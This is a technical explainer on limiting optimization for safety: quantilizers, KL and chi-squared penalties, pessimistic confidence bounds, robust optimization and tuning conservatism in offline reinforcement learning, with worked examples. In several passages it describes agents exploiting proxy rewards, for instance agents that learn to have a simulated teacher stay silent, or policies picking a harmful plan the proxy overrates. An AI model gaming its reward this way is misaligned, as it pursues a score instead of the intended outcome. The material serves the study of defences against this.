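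The protection a ratio cap gives still depends on how the reference policy behaves in each situation. Vyas and colleagues note that if a user pastes a text into the prompt and asks for a copy, even the safe model will reproduce it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the ratio cap and still enable verbatim copying. If one in a million of the assistant's drafts is harmful on average across all requests, half the drafts may still be harmful for some requests, and for those even q = 0.5 could make harm certain.

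Cohen and colleagues write that when bad outcomes are very unlikely under the reference policy, a KL limit keeps them very unlikely. This is true only when the budget is small compared with ln(1/p0), the KL divergence needed to make a harm certain if its probability under the reference policy is p0. For a one-in-a-million harm, that is 13.8 nats. A budget of 1 nat limits the probability of harm to 9.5%, and a budget of 0.1 nats limits it to 1.2%, which is still 12,000 times the base rate.

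Cohen and colleagues gave their agents KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats. Some of these agents learned to have the teacher say nothing, which earned a neutral score and added little further KL divergence. The researchers doubted that a real teacher would repeatedly answer with silence in even one in 22,000 conversations, and inferred that their 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats from real teachers. That inference works for an agent that is always silent, but the 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time. An agent that is silent in half its conversations could be within 10 nats of teachers who are silent in only five in ten billion conversations.

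A designer with a tolerance T for the probability of harm, where T is above p0, can work backwards from the same formulas:

- quantile size: q ≥ p0/T
- chi-squared divergence: χ² ≤ (T − p0)²/(p0(1 − p0))
- KL budget, when T is small: K ≤ about T · ln(T/p0) − (T − p0)

Kwa and colleagues use the first term of the KL rule to approximate the KL divergence from producing one rare output a small share of the time. For a tolerance of 1%, the rules give q = 0.0001, a chi-squared divergence of 100 and a KL budget of 0.082 nats. The quantilizer at that setting is 9.2 nats from the reference policy, yet it is as safe against this harm as a policy that can diverge from the reference in any way within 0.082 nats.

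All three rules require an estimate of p0, the rate at which the reference policy does harm, whichever measure of divergence is used. The measure does change how much an error in that estimate affects the harm limit. If p0 is ten times higher than the designer thought, the quantilizer's harm limit rises from 1% to 10%. With a KL budget of 0.082 nats, it rises only from 1% to 1.3%, because the budget was already tight.

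### Quantilizers and bits of choice

A critic can argue that a quantilizer is merely a perfect optimizer that must express its choice in log₂(1/q) bits. The argument has two halves:

1. Suppose the reference policy picks strategies at random, and any strategy that takes b bits to describe makes up at least 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ of them, for some modest constant c. The best b-bit strategy then fills at least the top fraction q = 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ by itself or alongside better ones. A quantilizer with that q does at least as well as an optimizer limited to b bits.
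2. List strategies drawn from the reference policy. One from the top fraction q will probably appear within a few times 1/q entries. An optimizer can name its position using about log₂(1/q) bits, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer's threshold.

The critic concludes that quantilizers fail as a safety measure, because researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was not enough.

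The conclusion doesn't follow from the equivalence, which is about proxy reward. If the restricted optimizer chooses from n fresh drafts by the reference policy, it is doing best-of-n sampling. No draft becomes more than n times as likely as under the reference policy, so the optimizer has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. With 10 bits it can choose among 1,024 drafts, and its chance of harm in the running example is about 0.1%, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024.

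How small q must be depends on the reference policy. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer that starts from random commands needs a very small q to make coffee. At that setting, it might be just as easy to select a short program that does something dangerous. If people steering the robot by joystick succeed half the time, a quantilizer over their actions can use q = 0.25, a KL budget of only 2 bits. A budget of 20 bits is enough to single out a one-in-a-million plan under any reference policy.

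The systems still differ in two ways. If the optimizer reuses one fixed list, the harmful plan is either absent every time or chosen every time, so failures are correlated. An optimizer that searches hard might also affect the world through its computation, for example by corrupting nearby memory, and counting output bits would not measure that effect.

### Why impact weights do not convert

An impact penalty measures changes in the world, while q, K and β concern changes in the policy's probabilities. Neither kind of change determines the other. An assistant that always used one rare wording for a harmless email could be 14 nats from its reference policy without changing anything important in the world.

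The reverse happened in the insulin simulation, where Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that stays close to the reference policy's actions but tends to give slightly less insulin. Over time, the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward. Penalizing divergence in the states and actions that the policy reaches worked much better, raising the true reward from the reference policy's −72.6 thousand to −47.6 thousand. Even that penalty depends on how often the reference policy visits a state, so it penalizes rare but harmless states and doesn't penalize common but harmful ones.

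The first impact example shows why no formula can connect λ to K. The measure gave an ordinary plan an impact of 0.4 and the harmful plan 1.0. Suppose the assistant picks among tied plans as often as the reference policy would, and the reference policy always drafts some plan:

| λ | What the assistant does | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful plan | 13.8 nats |
| 2 | ordinary plan | 0.000001 nats |
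| 3 | nothing | infinite |

As λ rises, the KL divergence falls almost to zero and then becomes infinite. The base rate p0 affects the first two KL figures but not which λ excludes the harmful plan. A designer could still train agents at several values of λ and measure their KL divergence, but the resulting table would apply only to that task, reference policy and impact measure.

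## Pessimism levels from confidence bounds and ambiguity sets

Impact weights, quantile sizes and KL coefficients depend on a number that the designer may be unable to observe, such as the base rate of harm. One form of pessimism subtracts a margin from each estimated value. The designer can calculate this margin using only the amount of data, the range of possible rewards and a chosen limit on how often the margin may be too small.

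### Choosing between two actions

Suppose a system has a log of results for two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Action A has 1,000 results that average 0.70, and action B has ten that average 0.85. A plain maximizer picks B, although ten results are weak evidence.

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to stray from the true mean. For two actions and an error probability δ, it gives the margin

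√( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, both averages are then within their margins of the true means. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.047 for A and 0.468 for B. Subtracting each margin from its average gives *lower confidence bounds* of 0.653 for A and 0.382 for B, so a pessimistic system picks A. If B's average stayed at 0.85, the system would switch to B once B had 57 results.

The margin equals κ/√n, where the pessimism multiplier κ is √(ln(4/δ)/2) and δ is the probability that some margin is too narrow. κ is 1.48 at δ = 0.05 and 2.76 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so reducing δ by a factor of 50,000 less than doubles the margin. However, δ is not the probability of harm, and it doesn't limit how bad the chosen action is when a margin fails.

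The best action's true value is at most its lower bound plus twice its margin. The chosen action's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The system therefore loses at most twice the best action's margin. This limit doesn't depend on the amount of data on bad actions. It is 0.094 if the log contains 1,000 results for the best action, 0.30 for 100 results, and 0.94 for ten.

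Without a margin, more data may not help. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The good action has a mean reward of 1, the bad one has a mean of 0, and each result has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains only one result for the bad action, and the rest are for the good one. Picking the action with the higher average chooses the bad one at least 7.5% of the time, however large the log, because its single result may be high by luck. With their margin at δ = 0.05 and a large log, this mistake happens about once in 70,000 times.

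### Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that systems that can experiment usually add a bonus to uncertain estimates to encourage exploration. Offline methods subtract this term instead.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a lower-confidence-bound algorithm for tasks with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For every state and action, it does the following:

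1. Estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a margin.
3. Raise negative results to zero, and cap the rest at the most that the remaining steps could earn.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when estimating the step before.

Subtracting the margin at every step keeps a chance overestimate late in the task from inflating the value of every earlier action that leads to it.

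If the margins cover the estimation errors at every state, action and step with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The data therefore need not cover every policy. For example, a dataset of competent driving can be enough to learn to drive well, even with few examples of bad driving. The learned policy also need not stay close to the one that produced the data, whereas a KL penalty with a fixed β keeps penalizing a rare action even after plenty of data has shown that it is good.

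Real datasets seldom contain the same situation many times, so the algorithm has to generalize. Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, φ, and assume that rewards and transitions depend linearly on them. The margin is then

κ · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), with κ = c · d · H · √( ln(2dHK/δ) ).

Here K is the number of recorded episodes, and Λ is a matrix that summarizes the values of φ in the data at that step. The paper writes κ as β and δ as ξ. The square root on the left is small where the data contain many similar cases. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1) for a pair with n results, almost the same as in the two-action example.

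### Why designers tune κ anyway

The formula depends only weakly on δ but strongly on the size of the problem. With five states and two actions in each (d = 10), H = 20, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, κ is about 853c. Reducing δ to one in a million raises κ by only 26%, while doubling the horizon more than doubles it.

The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant c. If c is 1 and the data cover all ten pairs evenly, each pair has about 1,000 results at each step and the margin is about 27. No policy can earn more than 20 in total, so the algorithm sets every estimate to zero and has no basis for choosing between actions. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about ten million episodes.

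The theoretical κ is so large partly because the proof must cover every state, action and step at once, in the worst environment the assumptions allow. Jin and colleagues prove that their guarantee is optimal only up to factors of d and H, and they note that splitting the data can reduce κ's dependence on d.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that results vary as much as their range allows. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding-style margins overly pessimistic and recommends Bernstein-style ones, which use the variance in the data. For values between 0 and 20 with a standard deviation of 2, a pair with 1,000 results has a Hoeffding margin of about 0.63 and a Bernstein margin of about 0.08, ignoring constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues show that learning with a Bernstein margin needs close to the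 minimum possible amount of data, but their formula contains a constant specified only as "sufficiently large".

Learning the reward from people's choices adds another source of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) points out that mistakes in the learned reward carry over into planning, which makes a valid margin harder to design.

A designer who wants a usable policy therefore usually tunes κ, which raises the separate problem of comparing values of κ without testing the resulting policies. If κ is smaller than the theory requires, the guarantee for the chosen δ no longer applies. The theory still provides the shape of the margin, which indicates where to be more cautious but not how cautious to be overall.

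### Choosing the radius of an ambiguity set

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) plans for the worst case over an ambiguity set that contains every probability distribution within some radius of the observed one. The radius plays the role of κ.

Take action A again, with 1,000 results that average 0.70, and suppose their standard deviation is 0.3. Within a small chi-squared radius ρ, the lowest possible average is

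0.70 − 0.3 · √ρ.

An ordinary confidence bound subtracts z standard errors from the average, where the standard error is 0.3/√n. This bound equals the worst-case average when ρ = z²/n. The error probability used above corresponds to z = 2.24, so ρ = 5.0/1,000 = 0.005 and the worst-case average is 0.679. For small changes in the distribution, KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so the matching KL radius is about 0.0025 nats.

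*Wasserstein distance* measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For example, lowering a tenth of the results by 0.5 each gives a distance of 0.05. A standard bound on the gap between the observed and true distributions gives a radius of √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)), the same as the Hoeffding margin.

| Method, with 1,000 results | Margin or radius | Worst-case average for A |
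|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding margin | 0.047 | 0.653 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.047 | 0.653 |
| Chi-squared ball | 0.0050 | 0.679 |
| KL ball | 0.0025 nats | 0.679 |

The chi-squared and KL radii are less cautious because they use the measured spread, but they rely on an approximation that is poor for small samples. With B's ten results and the same standard deviation, the chi-squared bound is 0.637, only slightly below A's, whereas B's Hoeffding bound was far below A's.

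These radii are just large enough to bound one average. A designer who wants the ball to contain the whole true distribution needs a larger radius. With 100 possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the KL radius for 1,000 results is about 0.062 nats, 25 times as large. For Wasserstein balls, the amount of data needed to shrink the radius rises with the number of dimensions. If each result is a list of ten measurements, halving the radius takes roughly 1,000 times as much data.

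The balls also differ in which outcomes they can include. The chi-squared and KL balls only reweight outcomes that appear in the data, so a catastrophe that has never occurred has probability zero in every distribution they contain. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give it positive probability, but the designer has to decide how far the catastrophe is from the observed outcomes.

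### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that worst-case value is the wrong target for training on human feedback. It proposes minimizing worst-case *regret*, the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same possible reward.

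Suppose the proxy's errors on all possible responses to a prompt may add up to at most b. The worst case for value spends the whole budget on lowering the response that the policy uses most, so DRO maximizes

E_π[R̂] − b · (probability of the policy's most likely response).

This penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, but not on which responses the proxy prefers. The worst case for regret instead raises the reward of a response that has a high proxy reward but a low probability under the policy. The policy therefore has little need to put probability on low-scoring responses as a hedge against regret.

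For three responses with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the two methods choose these probabilities:

| Budget b | Objective | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0 | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | worst-case value | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | worst-case regret | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 2 | worst-case value | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |
| 2 | worst-case regret | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.88 |

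With the larger budget, the worst-case value method gives the worst response the same probability as the best, so Wang and colleagues consider it too cautious. They prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret method gets at least as much true reward as the worst-case value method.

The running example violates that condition, because the proxy ranks the harmful plan first. Suppose there are a million possible plans, one of them harmful. With b = 2, maximizing worst-case value spreads probability evenly across the plans and does harm one time in a million. The regret method always carries out the harmful plan until b reaches nearly a million, because any one of the ordinary plans might be underrated, and adding a little probability to each barely reduces that regret.

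Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The gold reward came from a separate reward model that agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of comparisons. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms without a robust term.

| Method | Highest gold reward | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, budget grows with KL | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
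| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The advantage over worst-case value is large, but the simpler regret method did no better than ordinary training. Much of the gain over GRPO therefore depends on how the method sets and applies the budget.

Wang and colleagues base that budget on measured disagreement between reward models rather than on a sample size. They score a pilot sample of the initial model's responses with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and use the average disagreement as a first guess. They then let the budget grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, and tune the growth rate on validation data scored by the stronger model. A designer needs a better judge than the proxy to follow this procedure.

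### Why a chi-squared penalty is pessimistic and a KL penalty is not

A KL penalty resembles pessimism because it discourages responses on which the reward model has little data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose and that a chi-squared penalty is strong enough.

Their argument builds on the same kind of bound that Tang and colleagues use, in which the average error under a new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) · ε. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Now subtract β times half the chi-squared divergence from the proxy reward. The penalty grows faster than the possible error, so the penalized score can exceed the true reward by at most

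ε + ε²/(2β),

however far the policy moves. With ε and β both at 0.01, that is 0.015. Apart from this small amount, the penalized score is a lower bound on the true reward, as pessimism requires.

A KL penalty does not guarantee a small error, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a large chi-squared divergence, which allows a large error.

The best policy under the chi-squared penalty makes an action at most 1 + (R_max − R̄)/β times as likely as before, where R_max is the highest proxy reward and R̄ is the reference policy's average. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding factor is exponential in 1/β. The table compares them in the version of the running example where one draft in 50 is unusually good:

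| β | KL: good plan | KL: harmful plan | Chi-squared: good plan | Chi-squared: harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.012% | 7% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.55% | 12% | 0.0011% |
| 0.05 | 48% | 52% | 22% | 0.0021% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.01, the chi-squared penalty yields a good plan almost every time with a 0.01% chance of harm. No KL coefficient comes close to that combination, so the comparison holds even though the same β is stricter with chi-squared than with KL. A designer can calculate β from a tolerance T for harm, using β ≥ (R_max − R̄)/(T/p0 − 1), but this still requires the base rate p0.

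Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with data that cannot show which of two rare actions is good. The reference policy takes a safe action, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It takes each rare action with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. One rare action has a reward of 1, while the other and all remaining actions have a reward of 0. The dataset may well include neither rare action, so the reward model may confuse them. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.07, the KL-regularized policy takes the worthless rare action 56% of the time, and the chi-squared policy takes it about 0.5% of the time. A somewhat larger β would help the KL policy here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case where no β gives good results.

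They turned the idea into a training method called χPO, a small change to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons and implicitly uses a KL penalty. χPO uses both penalties, and the chi-squared one provides the protection. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
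|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the noise at the standard setting (first row), but a badly chosen β does much less damage with χPO.

The theoretical setting for β is as impractical as the theoretical κ. It falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons but grows as exp(2·R_max). With rewards from 0 to 5 and 100,000 comparisons, it is roughly 700 before including an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor. The experiments used 0.05 and 0.005. A sharper formula requires knowing how well the data cover the policy the designer hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose that value from data.

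### Best-of-n as an imperfect form of pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same analysis to best-of-n sampling. Let C be the coverage of the responses that the designer hopes to find, defined as the average of how many times likelier they are under an ideal policy than under the reference policy. With rewards up to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most about

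C/n + ε · √n.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response, and it falls as n grows. The second is the risk of drawing one that the reward model overrates, and it rises with n. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the second term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A single number therefore controls both how widely the system searches and how cautious it is. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, best-of-n cannot match the best achievable guarantee, even if the designer knows C and ε. It can match it when no response is much more likely under the ideal policy than under the reference policy.

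Their alternative also draws n responses, but it chooses among them at random, with weights that approximate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. β sets how cautious the method is, and n can be as large as the computing budget allows. In the example, the best β is ε/√C ≈ 0.003, and the shortfall is about 0.03, compared with 0.2 for best-of-100. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not decline. The designer still has to choose β. The designer can estimate ε from a sample of true-reward judgements, but C depends on responses that the designer hasn't yet identified.

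### Errors that more data cannot reveal

All these margins rely on the assumption that the data record the right quantity with random noise. Jin and colleagues make this assumption explicit by requiring that the dataset's rewards and transitions come from the environment where the policy will act. If the dataset records a proxy reward, the lower bound applies only to the proxy.

Suppose reviewers rate confident but wrong answers 0.2 too high on average. With ten ratings, the Hoeffding margin is 0.468, which happens to cover the error. After 54 ratings it no longer does, and with a million the margin is only 0.0015, around an average that is still 0.2 too high. In the running example, thousands of logged proxy scores for the harmful plan would put that plan's lower bound close to 2, well above any ordinary plan.

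A designer can subtract a second margin for this kind of error, but must base its size on something other than the proxy data. Wang and colleagues compare the proxy with a better judge, which reveals only the errors that the judge doesn't share, on the responses in the pilot sample. Cohen and Hutter instead use Bayesian pessimism to try to cover unknown events through the agent's prior beliefs, so the protection depends on whether those beliefs include the right possibilities.

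## Tuning conservatism in offline reinforcement learning without online tests

The theoretical pessimism margins are usually too wide to use, so developers of offline reinforcement learning tune a conservatism coefficient instead. The simplest way is to train a policy at each setting, run all the policies in the real environment and keep the best. But developers use offline learning mainly where running an untested policy is dangerous or expensive, as in medicine or industrial control. They need a way to choose the coefficient from recorded data alone, or a method that is less sensitive to the coefficient.

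### What each coefficient multiplies

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) makes the value estimates pessimistic. It learns Q̂(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows action a in state s, by minimizing

fitting error + α · (average Q̂ over sampled actions − average Q̂ over recorded actions).

The fitting error measures how far the estimates are from the recorded rewards. The second term lowers the estimates for actions the system might take and raises them for actions in the data. A larger α makes the system more cautious.

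*TD3+BC* keeps ordinary value estimates and restrains the policy. It chooses the policy's action π(s) to maximize

w · Q̂(s, π(s)) / (average size of Q̂) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating the recorded actions. The coefficient w multiplies the value estimate, so a larger w is less cautious.

*MOPO* learns an ensemble of models of the environment and trains the policy inside them. At each step the policy receives

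predicted reward − η · uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is the spread in the models' predictions. A larger η is more cautious.

α and η have to scale with the reward, as do the impact weight λ and the KL coefficient β. w does not need to be rescaled, because TD3+BC divides by the average absolute value of Q̂.

### How much the best setting varies

Developers often test these methods on D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earns about 0 and an expert about 100. *Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists tuned coefficients for extreme Q-learning (XQL). XQL weights each recorded action by exp((Q̂ − V)/β), where V is a baseline value for the state. KL regularization produces the same exponential weighting, and a larger β again makes the method more cautious.

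| Robot | Half-trained policy | Replay of its training | Half-trained and expert mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hopper | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 5 | 2 |

For Walker2d, the best β varies fivefold with the source of the data. Across all the D4RL datasets in the paper, it ranges from 0.5 to 10, and the same change of source can move it in either direction. Replacing human demonstrations with a dataset that includes runs by an imitator raises the best β from 0.5 to 5 for a hammering task but lowers it from 5 to 0.8 for pen twirling.

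Using β = 2 everywhere lowered XQL's average score from 83.7 to 73.6 on the three robots above, and from 83.8 to 67.3 on mazes. Some of the drop is noise, since another set of runs on the same robots with the same β averaged 75.5.

Other methods are also sensitive to their settings. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) compare methods on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. With standard settings, CQL was the best of the earlier methods on one dataset but scored −292 on another, where MOPO and two other methods scored between −110 and −130. They also trained MOPO policies at a range of penalty weights and found that a small change in the weight could produce very different behaviour.

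### Online tuning in published results

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, say that many offline learning papers report scores after extensive tuning in the target environment, often without documenting the number of test runs, though they don't count these papers. ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC, is one example of heavy tuning. Its developers used different settings for each D4RL dataset, with the weight on imitation ranging from 0.0005 to 1.

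Published scores therefore reflect the tuning budget as well as the algorithm. To separate the two, Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine datasets. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the published ranges. They repeatedly took eight of these policies and simulated a designer who tests them one episode at a time, concentrates on those that look best and finally picks one.

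No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC was the best on five of the nine datasets at at least one testing budget, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) was the best on four. On datasets other than the walking and running robots, MOPO and two related methods never ranked above sixth and never beat plain imitation. Their developers had originally tested them only on those robots.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. A designer who tries each policy only once may pick one of these weaker policies because of a lucky episode.

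A coefficient that works in one implementation may also fail in another. On Hopper's mixed expert dataset, Gao, Li and colleagues list a CQL score of 105.4, while Jackson and colleagues obtained 12.2 with their own code. The implementations may differ in more than the coefficient, but a designer who copied a published α could still get either score.

### Estimating each policy's value from the data

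*Offline policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would perform without running it. One common method, *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), keeps the policy fixed and repeatedly adjusts Q̂(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q̂(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next recorded state and γ discounts later rewards. The average of Q̂ over the recorded starting states, with the policy choosing the actions, is the estimate of the policy's value. A designer can train a policy at each setting and pick the one with the highest estimate.

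Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 256 policies per task, across simulated control problems that included a humanoid with 56 joints to control. They used three algorithms that learn values in the same way but differ in how closely the policy follows the data:

- Behaviour cloning imitates all recorded actions.
- Critic-regularized regression (CRR) imitates recorded actions but favours those with high estimated value.
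- D4PG maximizes estimated value with no tie to the data.

They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value. The estimates the algorithms produced during training were too high on every task. They were worst for D4PG, followed by CRR and then behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policies but actually produced the worst.

Re-estimating the values with FQE reduced the errors. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between estimated and true value was above 0.9 on most tasks, so FQE put the policies in nearly the right order. The correlation remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

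Paine and colleagues also measured how much a designer would lose by choosing the best of the five policies with the highest estimates. The loss was often close to zero for behaviour cloning and CRR, but the designer would still have to run all five to find the best. FQE also has its own settings, and Paine and colleagues leave open how to choose them from data.

### Tuning inside a learned model

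Another approach is to learn a model of the environment and use it as a simulator. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, call this a *calibration model*. Theirs chains together recorded transitions. When the agent takes an action, the model finds the most similar transitions and returns the outcome of one of them. If none is close enough, it ends the episode and gives the agent the lowest total reward in the data.

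On two small control tasks, the settings chosen using this model were as good as those from a full search in the real environment, even with only 500 recorded steps. Neural network models trained on the same kind of data were less reliable.

The method failed on Cartpole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. A near-optimal policy almost never drops the pole, so a model built from its data never simulated a fall, and most settings looked excellent. Data from a careful operator can lack examples of the failures that a conservatism coefficient is supposed to prevent.

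Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues tuned learning rates and similar settings for agents that continue to learn after deployment, so their successes are only indirect evidence about conservatism coefficients. Their error bound is very loose because it grows with the square of the number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 15,000 steps, if the transition probabilities are off by 0.001, the bound allows an error of 112,500 in the estimated total reward, although the true total cannot exceed 15,000.

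*TOReL* applies the idea directly to offline algorithms. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of models of the environment. Choose the models' own settings to minimize the sum of their prediction error and their disagreement with one another.
2. Train a policy with the offline algorithm at each candidate setting.
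3. Simulate each policy in the models and pick the setting with the highest median return.

The researchers applied TOReL to IQL, ReBRAC, MOPO and a related method, MOReL. On 18 of 28 tuning tasks, the simulated return had a statistically significant correlation above 0.5 with the true return. They also tested four other evaluation methods on ten of the tasks. TOReL's metric met the same standard on six of these, FQE's on four, and the other three methods' on at most one each.

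In this comparison, every setting TOReL chose performed at least as well in the real environment as those the other methods chose. Tuning ReBRAC by online testing took between 5,000 and 36,000 environment samples to match TOReL on four datasets, and did not match it within the budget on a fifth. These results have no error bars because repeating about 2,000 experiments would have taken too many resources.

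A theorem in the paper uses the sum from step 1 to limit how far a policy that is optimal for the ensemble can fall short of the best policy. At a discount factor of 0.99, a sum of 0.001 guarantees only that the shortfall is at most 62% of the largest possible. The theorem also needs the sum for all states and actions that any policy might reach, but designers can measure prediction error only on recorded ones. The sum is therefore more useful for comparing models than for guaranteeing performance.

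### Why evaluators fail on the riskiest policies

An evaluator must extrapolate to estimate the outcome of an action that is not in the data. Policies trained with weak conservatism take more of these actions, so the evaluator is least reliable for the policies that the coefficient is meant to exclude, as the D4PG results show.

Choosing the setting with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose a cautious setting has a true value of 0.70, which the evaluator estimates exactly. Ten looser settings each have a true value of 0.60, but their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each loose setting has a 37% chance of looking better than the cautious one, and there is a 99% chance that at least one does. The designer therefore almost always picks a loose setting, whose true value is 0.10 lower.

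The designer could subtract a margin from uncertain estimates, but choosing the size of that margin is the same problem as choosing how conservative to be. Swazinna and colleagues add that if an evaluator were more accurate than the estimates used in training, developers should train with it instead.

One partial solution is to compare only policies that stay close to the data, where Paine and colleagues found FQE's rankings reliable. This requires deciding in advance how close the policies must be. Another is to look for disagreement within an ensemble, as Fellows and colleagues do in SOReL, a companion method that also predicts a policy's return. On datasets they collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, SOReL's average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. With too little HalfCheetah data, its diagnostics correctly indicated that the prediction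 was unreliable.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a useful warning, but the designer must decide how much is too much. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If the data from a pole-balancing task contain no falls, every model may predict that the pole stays up.

### Guaranteeing improvement at many settings

*Adversarially trained actor critic* (ATAC), a method from 2022, makes a poor choice of coefficient less costly. It sets up a game between a policy and a critic that supplies the value estimates. Define the policy's apparent advantage as

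A(π, Q̂) = average over recorded states of [ Q̂(s, π(s)) − Q̂(s, a) ],

where a is the recorded action. The critic chooses Q̂ to minimize

A(π, Q̂) + c · (fitting error of Q̂),

and the policy chooses its actions to make A as large as possible, given how the critic will respond. A larger c ties the critic more closely to the data, which leaves it less room for pessimism, so a larger c is less cautious.

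If the policy copies the one that collected the data, A is zero whatever the critic does, so the policy can always get at least zero. The critic could choose the policy's true value function, which has no fitting error, so the A that results from its actual choice cannot exceed the policy's true advantage. The true advantage is therefore at least zero, which proves the guarantee for every c.

This assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent the true values and a policy that can imitate the data. With limited data, noise restricts how large c can safely be. Suppose the data-collecting policy picks action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. The recorded rewards average 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, but B's average may be a fluke:

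| c | Chance of choosing B | Average reward if B is worth 0.7 | Average reward if B is really worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Every positive c improves on the data-collecting policy if the recorded average is right, but the improvement is almost zero when c is small. If the average is wrong, a large c loses much more than a small one, so a designer can start with a small c at low risk. Like a lower confidence bound, the guarantee covers only the recorded reward.

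### Estimating the coefficient from the data

Gao, Li and colleagues replace XQL's tuned β with an estimate for each state. They assume that errors in the value estimates follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a skewed bell curve that often describes the largest of many random values. Under their assumptions, two percentiles of Q̂ over the recorded actions determine the spread of the errors, and they use that spread as β:

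β(s) = (83rd percentile − 63rd percentile) / 0.577.

If the percentiles are 5.6 and 5.0, β is about 1.04. The method learns both percentiles during training, so the designer never sets β directly.

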